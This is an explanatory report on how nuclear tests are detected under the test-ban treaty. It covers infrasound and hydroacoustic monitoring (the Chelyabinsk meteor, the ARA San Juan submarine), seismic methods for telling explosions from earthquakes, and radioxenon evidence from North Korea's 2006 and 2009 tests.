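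At the Washington summit of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to design a Joint Verification Experiment. It consisted of one explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another near Semipalatinsk that September. Scientists from both countries measured the yield of each (White House statement, Reagan Library, 1988). The US Air Force flew about 59 tonnes of American measuring equipment to the Soviet site, according to the captions in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*.

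The American method, called CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole close to the device. The shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and the rate of shortening gives the yield. The result doesn't depend on how well the deeper Earth transmits P waves, so seismologists could use it to check their own estimates. The Soviet Union also let the Americans take rock cores home. One of the Americans told the Los Angeles Times that they had never seen Soviet yields or geological data before (*Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*).

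The Nevada test cost $25 million. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* credits the experiment with making agreement on verification possible, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force in 1990. But one shared explosion at each site gives little data for calibration, and the cable method can't measure a secret test because the cable has to be placed beside the device.

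### Why states accept stations on their soil

The CTBT settled the old argument about staffing largely in the Soviet Union's favour. Host states own and operate their stations, under agreements with the CTBTO on how to build, maintain and run them. Digital signatures, tamper alarms and overlapping coverage now largely take the place of the foreign staff the West once wanted, so a government can take part without hosting a permanent foreign team.

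Equal access to the data explains why a state would join the system but doesn't fully explain why it would host a station, because signatories without stations get the same data. A host also gets equipment, training, and a better record of local earthquakes. Other users benefit too. Console reports that the GSETT-3 bulletins markedly improved the earthquake catalogues of the USGS and the International Seismological Centre.

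In May 2002 the CTBTO and the British government brought senior experts from 13 states to London to discuss civil uses, according to the CTBTO's *Senior Experts' Discussion on Civil and Scientific Applications of CTBT Verification Technologies*. The United States, Russia, China, Iran and Israel took part. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, member states agreed to share IMS data with tsunami warning centres. These benefits probably matter most to countries with no particular reason to fear a secret nuclear test. The nuclear powers have a more direct interest in watching one another.

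### Operating without a treaty in force

The treaty requires its monitoring system to be ready on the day the treaty enters into force, so in November 1996 the signatories set up the Preparatory Commission to build the system in advance. A state only has to sign the treaty to be a member, so the United States and China both belong. The commission has no end date other than the treaty's entry into force. It could build on the work of the centre in Virginia, which ran until February 2000. The centre's software moved to Vienna in stages, ending in early 2002.

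The arrangement leaves the CTBTO dependent on goodwill. In August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data to Vienna. Russia's deputy foreign minister said sending the data was voluntary.

In the treaty text, the negotiators settled the 1958 dispute about who should authorise on-site inspections. An inspection would need at least 30 votes from a 51-member Executive Council, so it would be neither automatic, as the West had wanted, nor subject to a single state's veto. But the council can't exist until the treaty is in force.

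## Infrasound and hydroacoustics: the Chelyabinsk meteor and the submarine San Juan

Nobody has set off a nuclear device in the air or the sea since states built the IMS, so its infrasound and hydroacoustic stations have never recorded the kind of test they are mainly meant to detect. Evidence of how well they work comes from other events, especially a meteor that exploded over Russia in 2013 and an Argentine submarine that sank in 2017.

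### Sound that circles the Earth

Infrasound is sound below 20 hertz (cycles per second). IMS stations use the range from 0.02 to 4 hertz, according to *Beyond the bomb* (Oleson, 2015). At 0.2 hertz a wave is about 1.7 kilometres long, and air absorbs very little energy from waves that long.

Layers in the atmosphere keep much of the sound from escaping upward. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold, and it bends away from air where it travels faster. The air cools with height for about the first ten kilometres, then warms again up to about 50 kilometres because ozone there absorbs sunlight. A wave that climbs into this warm layer at a shallow angle bends back to the ground, bounces and climbs again. High-altitude wind speeds up sound travelling with it, which strengthens this effect downwind and weakens it upwind.

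Models of the ducts are imperfect. *The utility of infrasound in global monitoring of extraterrestrial impacts* (Silber, 2024) examines a meteor that broke up over Tajikistan in July 2008. Stations 1,530 and 2,130 kilometres away recorded it, although the model had predicted no path to one of them. Silber thinks a weak, leaky duct carried the sound to that station.

Each station is an array of at least four microbarometers, which measure tiny changes in air pressure. The standard layout is a triangle with a fourth instrument in the middle, according to Natural Resources Canada's *IMS Infrasound Network*. As with a seismic array, the delays between sensors give the direction. For two sensors a distance *d* apart, and a wave moving at speed *c* and at an angle θ to the line between them,

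delay = (*d* / *c*) × cos θ

If two sensors are 1 kilometre apart and the wave moves at 340 metres a second, the delay between them is 2.9 seconds for a wave travelling along the line that joins them, 1.5 seconds for one at 60 degrees to the line and zero for one at right angles to it. The delay doesn't show which side of the line the wave came from, because mirror-image directions give the same result. A third sensor off the line resolves this, and also lets the software calculate the wave's speed instead of assuming it. Lines drawn on a map from two arrays, each in the direction the wave came from, cross near the source.

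Wind is the main source of unwanted noise. At the new station in Antarctica, each of the four sites has four hubs, and 24 noise-reducing lines spread out from each hub, as a photograph from the University of Alaska Fairbanks shows. Gusts differ from one inlet to the next and partly cancel, while a long infrasound wave reaches all the inlets almost at once. The lines don't filter out infrasound from ocean waves, which peaks near 0.2 hertz. The National Academies note that this is close to the frequency of the main signal from a 1-kiloton explosion.

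### The Chelyabinsk meteor

On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 19 metres across broke up near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, releasing energy fastest at a height of about 30 kilometres. The shock wave shattered thousands of windows. The explosion was the largest event the infrasound network had ever recorded, and 20 of the 42 stations then working detected it. The furthest was in Antarctica, 15,000 kilometres away (CTBTO, 2013). A station in Alaska, 6,500 kilometres away, recorded the sound passing three times (*Nothing escapes The Global Ear*, 2015). *The 2013 Russian fireball largest ever detected by CTBTO infrasound sensors* (Le Pichon, Ceranna and colleagues, 2013) reports waves that went twice around the globe, travelling up to about 85,000 kilometres over almost three days.

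CTBTO scientists soon suspected a meteor rather than a bomb, which explodes in one place, because the direction of the sound at the nearest stations changed as the source moved.

Twenty-two stations recorded nothing. *CTBT infrasound network performance to detect the 2013 Russian fireball event* attributes much of the difference between stations to the meteor's path, since stations broadside to it were most likely to detect it. That effect should be much weaker for a bomb. But background noise also mattered, and stations did better at night. Noise would make a nuclear test harder to detect too.

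Brown, Assink and colleagues, in *A 500-kiloton airburst over Chelyabinsk and an enhanced hazard from small impactors*, compared four ways of estimating the energy:

| Method | Best estimate (kilotons) | Range (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| Infrasound | 600 | 350–990 |
| Seismic waves | 430 | 220–630 |
| US government sensors | 530 | 450–640 |
| Brightness in videos | more than 470 | – |

They settled on about 500 kilotons, give or take 100. The infrasound estimate uses the wave's period, the time between one peak and the next, because larger explosions make waves with longer periods. Researchers developed this method for nuclear explosions, and *Physics of Meteor Generated Shock Waves in the Earth's Atmosphere* (2018) considers it more robust than using the wave's amplitude. It is still fairly rough. The top of the infrasound range is nearly three times the bottom, and Le Pichon and colleagues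 got 460 kilotons from the same network with the same general method.

An explosion of 500 kilotons is also an easy test, because it is a thousand times larger than the 500 tonnes that the CTBTO gives as the network's approximate detection threshold. The Tajikistan meteor is closer to the size that would worry a monitor. Silber estimates its energy at only 0.17 to 0.51 kilotons. A nuclear explosion releases about half its energy as radiation, so a bomb would need roughly twice the meteor's energy, about 0.3 to 1 kiloton, to make the same blast. That fits the claim, repeated in *Investigating the relationship between bolide entry angle and apparent direction of infrasound* (2025), that the network can detect a 1-kiloton explosion anywhere in the world, but one meteor near two stations can't establish worldwide coverage.

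Every three or four months, a meteor explodes with the energy of a kiloton or more of TNT. These explosions give analysts regular practice, but each is unannounced and at least as large as a small nuclear test, so someone has to establish what caused it.

### The deep sound channel

In most of the ocean, the water gets colder with depth, which slows sound. Further down, the temperature changes little, and the rising pressure speeds sound up again. Sound travels slowest in a layer about a kilometre deep at middle latitudes and nearer the surface toward the poles. Sound bends toward this layer from above and below, so much of it stays away from the surface and the seabed, where it would lose energy. Oceanographers call the layer the SOFAR channel, short for Sound Fixing and Ranging.

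The channel also reduces how much sound weakens as it spreads. In open water, the energy spreads over a growing sphere, so its intensity falls with the square of the distance. In the channel, the energy spreads mainly sideways, so its intensity falls only in proportion to the distance. At 10,000 kilometres from the source, spreading has reduced the amplitude to about 1% of its level at 1 kilometre in the channel, compared with 0.01% in open water.

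Brown, McFadden and colleagues (2026), in *A Search for Hydroacoustic Signals from Bolides*, use an empirical formula for the peak pressure *P*, in pascals, from an explosion in the channel:

*P* = 52,400,000 × (*W*^(1/3) / *R*)^1.13

*W* is the charge in kilograms of TNT and *R* is the distance in metres. One kilogram at 1,000 kilometres gives about 9 pascals, compared with typical background noise of 0.1 to 1 pascal. One kiloton at 10,000 kilometres gives about 120 pascals. The formula tends to overestimate the pressure from shallow explosions outside the channel, but the margin over background noise is very large.

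This is why 11 stations are enough for the oceans, while the IMS needs 170 seismic stations. Six of the 11 have hydrophones, or underwater microphones, hanging in the channel. The hydrophones are in groups of three, spaced about two kilometres apart, so that each group can give a sound's direction in the same way as an infrasound array. Most of these stations have one group on each side of an island, because the island blocks sound. The other five stations are seismometers on land near steep coasts, where underwater sound turns into ground vibration, and they are cheaper to reach. Underwater mountains and islands can still block a path entirely.

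### The loss of the San Juan

The Argentine submarine ARA San Juan last made contact at about 10:30 GMT on 15 November 2017, some 600 kilometres off Patagonia, with 44 people on board. At 13:51 GMT something in the same area made a short, sharp sound. Hydrophones at Ascension Island, about 6,000 kilometres away, recorded it 67 minutes later, and those at the Crozet Islands, about 7,700 kilometres away, some 20 minutes after that.

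The CTBTO's automatic software didn't report an event. Its designers had tuned it to find nuclear explosions and reject most other signals, to limit false alarms. *CTBTO's Data and Analysis Pertaining to the Search for the Missing Argentine Submarine*, by Nielsen, Zampolli and colleagues, describes how staff began a manual search on 20 November. They calculated the direction of the signals in a week of recordings, drew the directions as lines on a map, and looked for lines that crossed in the search area. The CTBTO told Argentina the result on 22 November. *Submarine Rescue Forensics*, published by the American maritime-security think tank CIMSEC, criticises the delay. If the sound was the hull collapsing, as seems likely, a faster analysis would not have saved the crew, but it might have improved the early search.

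Analysts were also lucky that the Crozet station was running. It had begun operating only on 29 December 2016, after what Haralabus, Stanley and colleagues (2017) call a 17-year saga in *Re-establishment of the IMS Hydroacoustic Station HA04, Crozet Islands, France*. Had the submarine been lost a year earlier, analysts would have had no second line to cross with the one from Ascension.

The analysts refined the position with the same fitting method they used for earthquakes. With the hydrophones alone, the 90% error ellipse covered 33,659 square kilometres and was nearly 1,000 kilometres long. At these distances, an error of half a degree in direction shifts the line by about 50 kilometres. Adding a faint P wave from one non-IMS seismometer in Argentina reduced the ellipse to 748 square kilometres. The estimated position moved only about 3 kilometres.

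On 1 December the Argentine Navy dropped a depth charge, equivalent to about 100 kilograms of TNT, at a known spot in the same waters. Both stations recorded it, and the CTBTO's estimated location was 39 kilometres from the announced position. A 500-tonne explosion would be about 5,000 times larger, so an underwater test of any military interest would have been very easy to detect.

Searchers found the wreck on 17 November 2018, about 900 metres down and just under 20 kilometres from the CTBTO's estimate. A circle of that radius covers some 1,250 square kilometres of seabed, so even a good estimate left a large area to search. Based on its published dimensions, the smaller ellipse narrowly missed the wreck, and an ellipse of that kind should miss the true location one time in ten.

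French analysts later got closer by using the depth charge for calibration. Because they knew where it had exploded, they could solve for the actual speed of sound along each path together with the submarine's position. *Analysis of Hydroacoustic Signals Associated to the Loss of the Argentinian ARA San Juan Submarine* (Vergoz, Cansi and colleagues, 2019) also used echoes from an underwater mountain and an island as extra measurements. The resulting estimate was 3.5 kilometres from the wreck, but the analysts presented it seven months after the discovery, so it was not a blind test.

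The depth charge also helped to establish what caused the original sound. An underwater explosion creates a gas bubble that swells, collapses and sends out a second pulse. The delay between the pulses depends on the size and depth of the charge, and should be the same in every direction. The delay was 0.454 seconds at both stations for the depth charge, but varied from 0.314 to 0.354 seconds for the San Juan, depending on the path. Vergoz and colleagues suggest that there were two implosions very close together. Heyburn, of the British monitoring group AWE Blacknest, adds that the sound had too much high-frequency energy for an earthquake.

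### The repair at Diego Garcia

The cable that broke in March 2014 served the northern of the two hydrophone groups at HA08, the station off Diego Garcia, and the southern group kept working. The break was 189 kilometres from shore and reduced coverage of the north central Indian Ocean, according to the U.S. Navy.

According to the CTBTO, a cable ship lowered a grapnel almost two kilometres to the seabed to cut the cable and bring up the end leading to the hydrophones. Nobody knew whether the hydrophones still worked, but they did, so the crew recovered the other end and spliced in a new length of better-armoured cable. Data began to flow again on 17 June 2026, restoring full coverage after a gap of 12 years and three months. The United States and the United Kingdom supported the work, with help from Denmark, Finland, Israel and Slovakia.

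### What sound adds to a seismic record

An explosion high in the air passes little energy to the ground. Infrasound might be the only clear wave signal from a small atmospheric test, the CTBTO's Pierrick Mialle told Oleson. Infrasound can also support the seismic record of an underground event, as a sign that the source was shallow, though quarry blasts produce infrasound too.

Hydrophones can help distinguish an explosion in the sea from an earthquake beneath it. They are much less useful for explosions in the air. Brown and colleagues' 2026 survey of 30 fireballs found only one possible hydroacoustic signal, and it was statistically weak. However, the survey cites a simulation of a lower explosion, in which 1 kiloton detonated a kilometre above the sea puts as much energy into the sound channel as 10 to 50 kilograms of TNT. Hydrophones could probably detect that at 1,000 kilometres.

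Neither infrasound nor hydroacoustic monitoring is much help with a deeply buried test far from the sea, because the rock muffles the explosion's push on the air and little sound reaches the deep ocean. Three days before the Chelyabinsk meteor, North Korea carried out an underground nuclear test. Ninety-four IMS seismic stations recorded it, but only two infrasound stations did.

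## North Korea 2006: telling a small nuclear test from an earthquake

On 3 October 2006 North Korea announced that it would conduct a nuclear test, and six days later it said it had done so. The test was the first declared one of the century. Only about 60% of the IMS was running, according to CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, and the explosion was probably smaller than a kiloton. Analysts had to rule out an earthquake, and then a large chemical explosion.

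### What the stations recorded

The IDC timed the event at 01:35:28 GMT on 9 October and gave it a magnitude of mb 4.1. More than 20 IMS seismic stations recorded it, one of them in South America, according to CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test*. *The Capability for Seismic Monitoring of the North Korean Test Site* (2007), a study by the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, lists 14 primary stations among them. Distant stations sometimes had clearer records than nearer ones. The signal was 25 times as large as the noise at an array in Finland, 6,700 kilometres away, but 15 times as large at one in Japan, 960 kilometres away.

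The best-placed array, at Wonju in South Korea, was about 440 kilometres from the test. Its signal was nearly 200 times as large as the noise, but the IDC had not yet brought the array into routine operation, so the bulletin did not use its data. Three of the stations already in operation could detect an event at the site only if its magnitude was at least about 3.5 to 3.75. By the Semipalatinsk relation, an explosion with between a third and a sixth of the test's yield could have fallen below that level.

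NORSAR also tried a method that works only for a site known in advance. It calculates when waves from that site would reach each station, checks how much the ground moved at those moments, and works out the largest event that could have gone unnoticed. For the North Korean site, this limit was about magnitude 3.0 with the stations available on the day of the test, and typically 2.3 to 2.5 once the Wonju array was included. The method can't show that a small event took place, but analysts can use it to choose which moments to examine more closely.

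The IDC's first automatic list came out within two hours, with an error ellipse of 2,389 square kilometres. Analysts reduced this to 880 square kilometres in the bulletin they issued on 11 October, as the CTBTO reported that year. The treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, so the estimate was just precise enough to define a search area. The CTBTO had to take staff and resources from other work to produce the bulletin that quickly.

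Murphy, Kohl and colleagues later estimated a location about 7 kilometres from the bulletin's by combining seismic data with the shape of the terrain and the position of a tunnel entrance in satellite images (*Exploitation of the IMS and Other Data for a Comprehensive, Advanced Analysis*). The USGS had used 31 stations to place the test very close to Mount Mantap, a 2,205-metre peak (Kim and Richards, 2007, *North Korean nuclear test*). Satellites had been detecting tunnelling in the area since the late 1990s.

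Yield estimates vary by a factor of nearly three. The Semipalatinsk relation gives about 0.34 kilotons for a magnitude of 4.1. NORSAR also used a relation for Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet Union's Arctic test site. This relation gives about 0.6 kilotons for the same magnitude and 0.9 for the USGS magnitude of 4.2. Murphy and colleagues compared the test's P waves with those of North Korea's larger 2009 test and estimated 0.9 kilotons at a depth of about 200 metres.

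### Depth

The IDC's bulletin for 9 October contained more than 100 events. According to Pearce's *North Korea*, the IDC's screening rules left ten, including the North Korean one. The other nine were not necessarily explosions, because an event survives screening whenever the rules fail to identify it as natural.

The simplest of these rules uses depth. Many earthquakes start tens of kilometres down, far deeper than anyone could place a bomb, so a reliable estimate of such a depth can rule out an explosion. A shallow depth leaves both possibilities open, because earthquakes also happen near the surface.

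Depth is hard to measure from far away because a deeper source with a slightly later start would produce almost the same arrival times at distant stations. A better clue is the echo that travels up from the source, reflects off the surface and follows the first P wave to the station. At a wave speed of 6 kilometres a second, the echo from a source 10 kilometres down arrives about 3.3 seconds after the first wave. From 200 metres down, the delay is less than a tenth of a second, and the two signals merge. The IDC's analysts fixed the North Korean event's depth at zero, which meant that the data were consistent with a source near the surface.

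### Body waves and surface waves

The traditional way to identify an explosion is to compare its body-wave magnitude, mb, with its surface-wave magnitude, Ms. Seismologists measure mb from P waves with a period of about one second, and Ms from surface waves with a period of roughly 10 to 20 seconds. For a given mb, a shallow earthquake usually has a clearly larger Ms than an explosion. Selby (2015) notes in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* that this rule comes from observation and that seismologists still don't fully understand its physical basis.

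In 2006 the comparison gave an unclear answer. *The Surface Wave Magnitude for the 9 October 2006 North Korean Nuclear Explosion* (2008) puts Ms at 2.94, and describes the test as the only explosion its authors had analysed that they couldn't easily identify from Ms and mb. Murphy and colleagues got almost the same value, 2.93. They cite a relation between surface-wave magnitude and yield from earlier tests:

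Ms = 2.10 + log₁₀ Y

An explosion of 0.9 kilotons should therefore have had an Ms of about 2.05. The measured value was 0.88 higher, so the surface waves were almost eight times as large as expected. A yield estimate based on those waves would be nearly 7 kilotons.

One possible cause is that the explosion released strain already in the rock, which added surface waves. Such a release normally also produces surface waves that shake the ground from side to side, which a symmetrical explosion would not. These waves were easier to measure in the 2009 test, and Murphy and colleagues calculated that the strain release they could identify there raised the average Ms by only 0.06.

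The expected value may be too low. Most of the tests behind the relation were larger than North Korea's or took place in softer rock, and many of those at Semipalatinsk also released strain in a way that weakened their surface waves. Murphy and colleagues doubted that a low expected value and the strain release together could explain the whole difference. They also considered whether the explosion pushed by different amounts vertically and horizontally, but they could not measure this well with their data. North Korea's next two tests, in 2009 and 2013, also had unusually high Ms, so the difference is probably related to the site or the way North Korea tests there.

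The comparison can also make other events look like explosions. In a 2007 CTBTO newsletter, the seismologist Paul Richards describes three mine collapses, in Germany in 1989 and in Russia and the United States in 1995, whose surface waves were weak enough to make them look like explosions. Records from closer stations showed that the waves had the opposite sign to an explosion's, because the ground had moved inward. *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets* (Ogden, Selby and colleagues, 2025) reports that some shallow earthquakes, in which one block of rock slides up over another, can also resemble explosions, and that the comparison screens out only about 40% of events as earthquakes.

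### P waves and S waves

A second comparison, of P waves with S waves, worked much better in North Korea. Analysts measure both in the same frequency band at a station within about 1,500 kilometres (regional distance), then divide the size of the P waves by the size of the S waves. A high ratio points to an explosion, because an explosion pushes outward and makes relatively weak S waves.

At such distances, analysts can choose from several kinds of P and S wave, and they often use the ratio Pn/Lg. Pn is a P wave that travels along the top of the mantle, just below the crust, and Lg consists of S waves travelling within the crust. These waves weaken at different rates on the way to a station, so analysts must first correct the ratio for the path.

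The Wonju array recorded both the 2006 test and an earthquake on 16 April 2002 less than 80 kilometres from the test. The two events had nearly the same body-wave magnitude, 4.08 for the test and 3.93 for the earthquake. The test's record starts with a large, abrupt P wave and contains little S-wave energy, while the earthquake's S waves are much stronger. Comparing neighbouring events at one station removes most of the differences due to the waves' path and the instrument.

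One earthquake is a small sample, but later work used many more. In *Body-Wave Methods of Distinguishing between Explosions, Collapses, and Earthquakes*, Walter, Dodge and colleagues measured Pn/Lg ratios for waves between 2 and 4 hertz at Mudanjiang, a station in China about 370 kilometres north of the test site. All six of North Korea's tests from 2006 to 2017 had clearly higher ratios than earthquakes on the Korean Peninsula, under the Yellow Sea and in northeastern China.

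The analysis excluded earthquakes whose waves had crossed the oceanic crust under the Sea of Japan. Such crust can block Lg waves, which makes an earthquake's ratio artificially high. This limits the method in practice, because an earthquake recorded at a single badly placed station could be mistaken for an explosion.

The ratio separates explosions from earthquakes much better above about 2 hertz than below it, probably because of how explosions produce S waves. Walter and colleagues discuss a series of chemical explosions in Nevada that American scientists surrounded with instruments to study this process. At low frequencies, most of the S waves seem to come from P waves and surface waves that scatter off irregularities in the nearby rock and turn into S waves. At high frequencies, the main source in hard rock seems to be movement along existing cracks. If scattering becomes less efficient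 as the frequency rises, an explosion's S waves weaken relative to its P waves, and the contrast with an earthquake grows. These results were preliminary, and no model yet reliably predicts an explosion's S waves.

The method has failed on some very deep Soviet tests. Some of North Korea's tests were probably also deep for their yield, but their ratios still identified them as explosions, and Walter and colleagues can't fully explain the difference.

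The P-to-S ratio has its biggest advantage with small events, because surface waves become hard to measure below about magnitude 3.5, while high-frequency P and S waves may still be clear at a nearby station. A magnitude 3.5 earthquake under the Kara Sea in 1997, near Russia's test site on Novaya Zemlya, had surface waves too weak to measure reliably, so analysts had to use P and S waves to identify it.

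Murphy and colleagues say that high-frequency Pn/Lg identified both the 2006 and 2009 tests unambiguously, while surface waves were inconclusive. Richards says regional data were needed to establish that the 2006 event was an explosion. Many of the useful stations, including Mudanjiang, were outside the IMS. Anyone can download Mudanjiang's data from an American archive.

More recently, analysts have tried to fit the whole seismogram with a source that combines expansion, slip on a fault and uneven squeezing. Ogden and colleagues at AWE Blacknest applied this method to all six North Korean tests and to five earthquakes. Expansion made up at least half of the best-fitting source for every test, while slip dominated for the earthquakes. But the results depend on the settings. When they changed the frequency band, a collapse that followed the 2017 test looked like an explosion.

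### Could it have been chemical explosives?

Wotawa and Becker point out in *Atmospheric Transport Modeling and Data Fusion in Support of Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that none of these methods can tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size, so the final proof has to come from radioactivity carried downwind.

This mattered more in 2006 than it would have for a large test. The Soviet Union set off a 660-tonne chemical explosion in 1960, which was within the range of yield estimates for North Korea's test. A government that wanted to appear to have a bomb could have filled a tunnel with several hundred tonnes of explosive and announced a nuclear test. Faking a 100-kiloton explosion this way would have been impractical.

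The United States was the first to report radioactive evidence. Within days, its director of national intelligence said that air samples from 11 October contained radioactive debris, confirming a nuclear explosion of less than a kiloton. The statement, which the Nautilus Institute quotes, didn't give the isotopes or their concentrations, so other governments had no data to check.

### Swedish measurements in South Korea

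*Measurements of radioxenon in ground level air in South Korea* (Ringbom, Elmgren and colleagues, 2009) describes how a Swedish team took a mobile xenon sampler to a site near the North Korean border chosen using weather forecasts. The sampler began collecting air on the evening of 11 October, less than three days after the test. The team took five 12-hour samples and sent them to Stockholm for analysis.

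The table shows what Ringbom and colleagues found, in millibecquerels per cubic metre of air (mBq/m³). One becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, so at 1 mBq/m³ a cubic metre of air has one decay about every 17 minutes.

| Start of sample (GMT) | Xe-133 | Xe-133m |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October, 21:02 | 1.48 | below limit |
| 12 October, 14:40 | 7.16 | below limit |
| 13 October, 02:40 | 2.00 | 0.58 ± 0.38 |
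| 13 October, 14:49 | 1.58 | below limit |
| 14 October, 02:49 | below limit | 0.96 ± 0.54 |
| Average background, November 2006 to January 2007 | 0.24 | no clear sign |

To measure the normal background, the team returned with an automatic station and measured 82 more samples at the same place. The highest contained 0.9 mBq/m³ of Xe-133. The October peak was about eight times the highest background reading and 30 times the average. The wind had been blowing from the direction of the test site, and there were very few other possible sources to the north.

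The evidence from Xe-133m is weaker. A firm detection would have helped rule out a reactor, but the two positive readings were less than two standard errors above zero. The last sample also contained Xe-131m, in proportions a nuclear test could not explain. Ringbom and colleagues suspect a second source, such as medical isotopes. Xe-135 had mostly decayed before the samples reached the laboratory.

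They also estimated how much gas had escaped. In a weather model, each becquerel released at the test site added about 10⁻¹⁶ becquerels to a cubic metre of air at the sampler. Dividing the peak concentration by this factor gives a release of about 7 × 10¹³ becquerels. A 1-kiloton explosion produces about 10¹⁶ becquerels of Xe-133, so roughly 0.7% had leaked. The uncertainty is large, but the result shows that a small leak would have been enough to produce the measured peak.

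Ringbom and colleagues call radioactive xenon the only independent confirmation that the explosion was nuclear. Their strongest evidence is the combination of a high Xe-133 peak, a suitable wind and a known explosion upwind three days earlier.

### Xenon at Yellowknife

The Swedish sampler was not part of the IMS. At the time, only 10 of the network's 40 planned xenon systems existed, all running experimentally. The one at Ussuriysk, in the far east of Russia, would have been close to the test, but it was not operating. The nearest stations that measured radioactive particles, at Takasaki and Okinawa in Japan and Sand Point in Alaska, detected nothing relevant, even when laboratories remeasured their filters. An underground test that leaked only gas would be expected to produce this result.

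The CTBTO's weather models, which trace how the wind carries a gas, predicted that the first working IMS station the xenon reached would be Yellowknife in northern Canada, some 7,500 kilometres from the test. They predicted that the plume would arrive on 22 October and peak on the 23rd and 27th. Yellowknife, where the usual level of Xe-133 is about 0.1 mBq/m³, recorded raised levels on the 21st and 25th, with somewhat lower values in between. Paul Saey, Andreas Becker and Gerhard Wotawa described the result in the CTBTO newsletter in July 2007.

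The double peak matched the prediction, except that each peak came two days early. It gives little information about when the gas escaped, because the models produced the same pattern for releases up to two days after the explosion. Saey, Becker and Wotawa think that mountains in Alaska and northern Canada shaped the pattern.

The obvious alternative source was Chalk River, a nuclear site in Ontario that made medical isotopes and regularly released xenon. It is more than 2,900 kilometres from Yellowknife, but much nearer than North Korea. In March 2005, Yellowknife had recorded a xenon peak consistent with a release of about 100 trillion becquerels from Chalk River.

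Stocki, Ungar and colleagues (2011), in *North Korean nuclear test of October 9th, 2006*, checked in three ways whether the xenon measured at Yellowknife could have come from Chalk River. Radiation detectors around Chalk River showed nothing exceptional in the first half of October 2006. The site's records for the period up to 21 October showed weekly xenon releases of 5 to 44 trillion becquerels, well below its largest. They also modelled a steady release from Chalk River and both a sudden and a slow leak from the North Korean site. Only the modelled North Korean releases matched the Yellowknife measurements.

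The wind is probably the most important part of this argument. Chalk River's releases were smaller than the roughly 70 trillion becquerels that the Swedish measurements implied for the test, but not small enough to rule out by size alone. The models also relied on seismic data for the time and place of the North Korean release. Without those data, a little extra Xe-133 in northern Canada would have been very hard to trace to North Korea.

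The CTBTO began posting the Yellowknife data for member states on 30 October and briefed them on 10 November, a month after the test.

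## North Korea 2009: a contained test with no radioactive trace

North Korea's second test, on 25 May 2009, produced much better seismic evidence than the first, but nobody publicly reported any radioactive gas or dust from it, the kind of evidence that had confirmed that the 2006 test was nuclear. Most specialists still concluded that the 2009 explosion was nuclear.

### A larger and clearer signal

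The explosion came at 00:54:43 GMT. The CTBTO's member states received an automatic estimate of its time, place and size at 02:24, before North Korea announced the test. CTBTO's *2009 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2009) gives a magnitude of 4.52, up from 4.1 in 2006, and an initial count of 39 seismic stations that recorded the event. Four days later, CTBTO's *Homing in on the event* (2009) put the count at 61, compared with 22 for the first test. The network had also grown from 89 seismic stations to 130, so the larger explosion explains only part of the increase.

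The first analysis placed the event within an area of 860 square kilometres, largely the same area as in 2006. Further work narrowed the position to within about 10 kilometres.

The yield is less certain. The USGS's page on the event, *M 4.7 Nuclear Explosion*, gives a higher magnitude than the CTBTO, and the relations between magnitude and yield for the Semipalatinsk and Nevada test sites turn each magnitude into a very different yield:

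| Magnitude | Yield by the Semipalatinsk relation | Yield by the Nevada relation |
|---|---|---|
| 4.52 (CTBTO) | 1.2 kilotons | 5.5 kilotons |
| 4.7 (USGS) | 2.2 kilotons | 9.2 kilotons |

Tibor Tóth, then head of the CTBTO, told reporters that the explosion was in the low kiloton range, according to SpaceWar. American intelligence put it at "a few kilotons". News media reported a Russian defence ministry estimate of 10 to 20 kilotons, which *North Korea's Nuclear Test* (Kristensen, 2009) contrasted with the modest seismic magnitude. Ten kilotons is just about possible if the rock under North Korea absorbs P waves as strongly as Nevada's does. Twenty kilotons would have produced a magnitude of nearly 5.0 even in Nevada, and neither organisation measured anything that large.

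Comparing the two North Korean tests largely avoids having to choose a relation, because the waves from both passed through much the same rock. Their magnitudes differ by 0.42, so under either relation the second explosion was between three and four times as large as the first.

CTBTO's *Next phase in the analysis* describes clear signs of an explosion in the signals, together with some features more typical of an earthquake. An explosion can produce such features by releasing strain already in the rock. The infrasound network also faintly detected the event. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test*, a 2010 analysis for the US Congress, reports that the sound matched an explosion of about three tonnes of TNT at the surface. The seismic waves implied roughly a thousand times as much energy, so the explosion must have been underground.

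### Waiting for xenon

The CTBTO had good reason to expect to detect xenon. It now had 22 noble-gas systems operating, up from 10, and some of the new ones were close to North Korea, in China, Japan and Russia. Its weather models predicted that any gas that escaped would first reach stations in Japan, Russia and the Philippines between 1 and 3 June.

The CTBTO detected no xenon then or in the following days that it could attribute to the test. By 12 June it was telling its members that detection after several weeks was unlikely. Discover's *The Mystery of the Missing Xenon* reported that month that it might already be too late to detect any. After three weeks, only about 6% of the original Xe-133 remains, and the wind has spread it thinly. On 15 June the US director of national intelligence said that North Korea had "probably" conducted a nuclear explosion. The same office had not used "probably"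 about the 2006 test, for which it had air samples.

Staff at the International Data Centre used the absence of xenon to estimate the most gas that could have escaped. They assumed a 4-kiloton nuclear explosion that released all its Xe-133 at once, and calculated the highest concentration that would have reached each working station. They then reduced the assumed release until the plume fell below the stations' detection limit of about one radioactive decay per second in 5,000 cubic metres of air. They concluded that the rock had held in more than 99.9% of the xenon.

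The 2006 test also held in more than 99% of its xenon, according to an estimate by the Swedish team that sampled air in South Korea that year. The team estimated a leak of about 7 × 10¹³ becquerels, or 0.7% of the xenon from a 1-kiloton explosion. A 4-kiloton explosion makes roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ becquerels of Xe-133, and 0.1% of that is 4 × 10¹³. The 2009 test could therefore have leaked over half as much gas as the first without contradicting the calculation.

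The 99.9% figure also depends on the assumed yield. If the yield was only 1.2 kilotons, the same limit on the leak corresponds to about 99.7% containment. The calculation covers only a prompt release. Gas that seeps out weeks later has partly decayed and may meet different winds. In 2013, xenon from North Korea's third test was detected only after 55 days.

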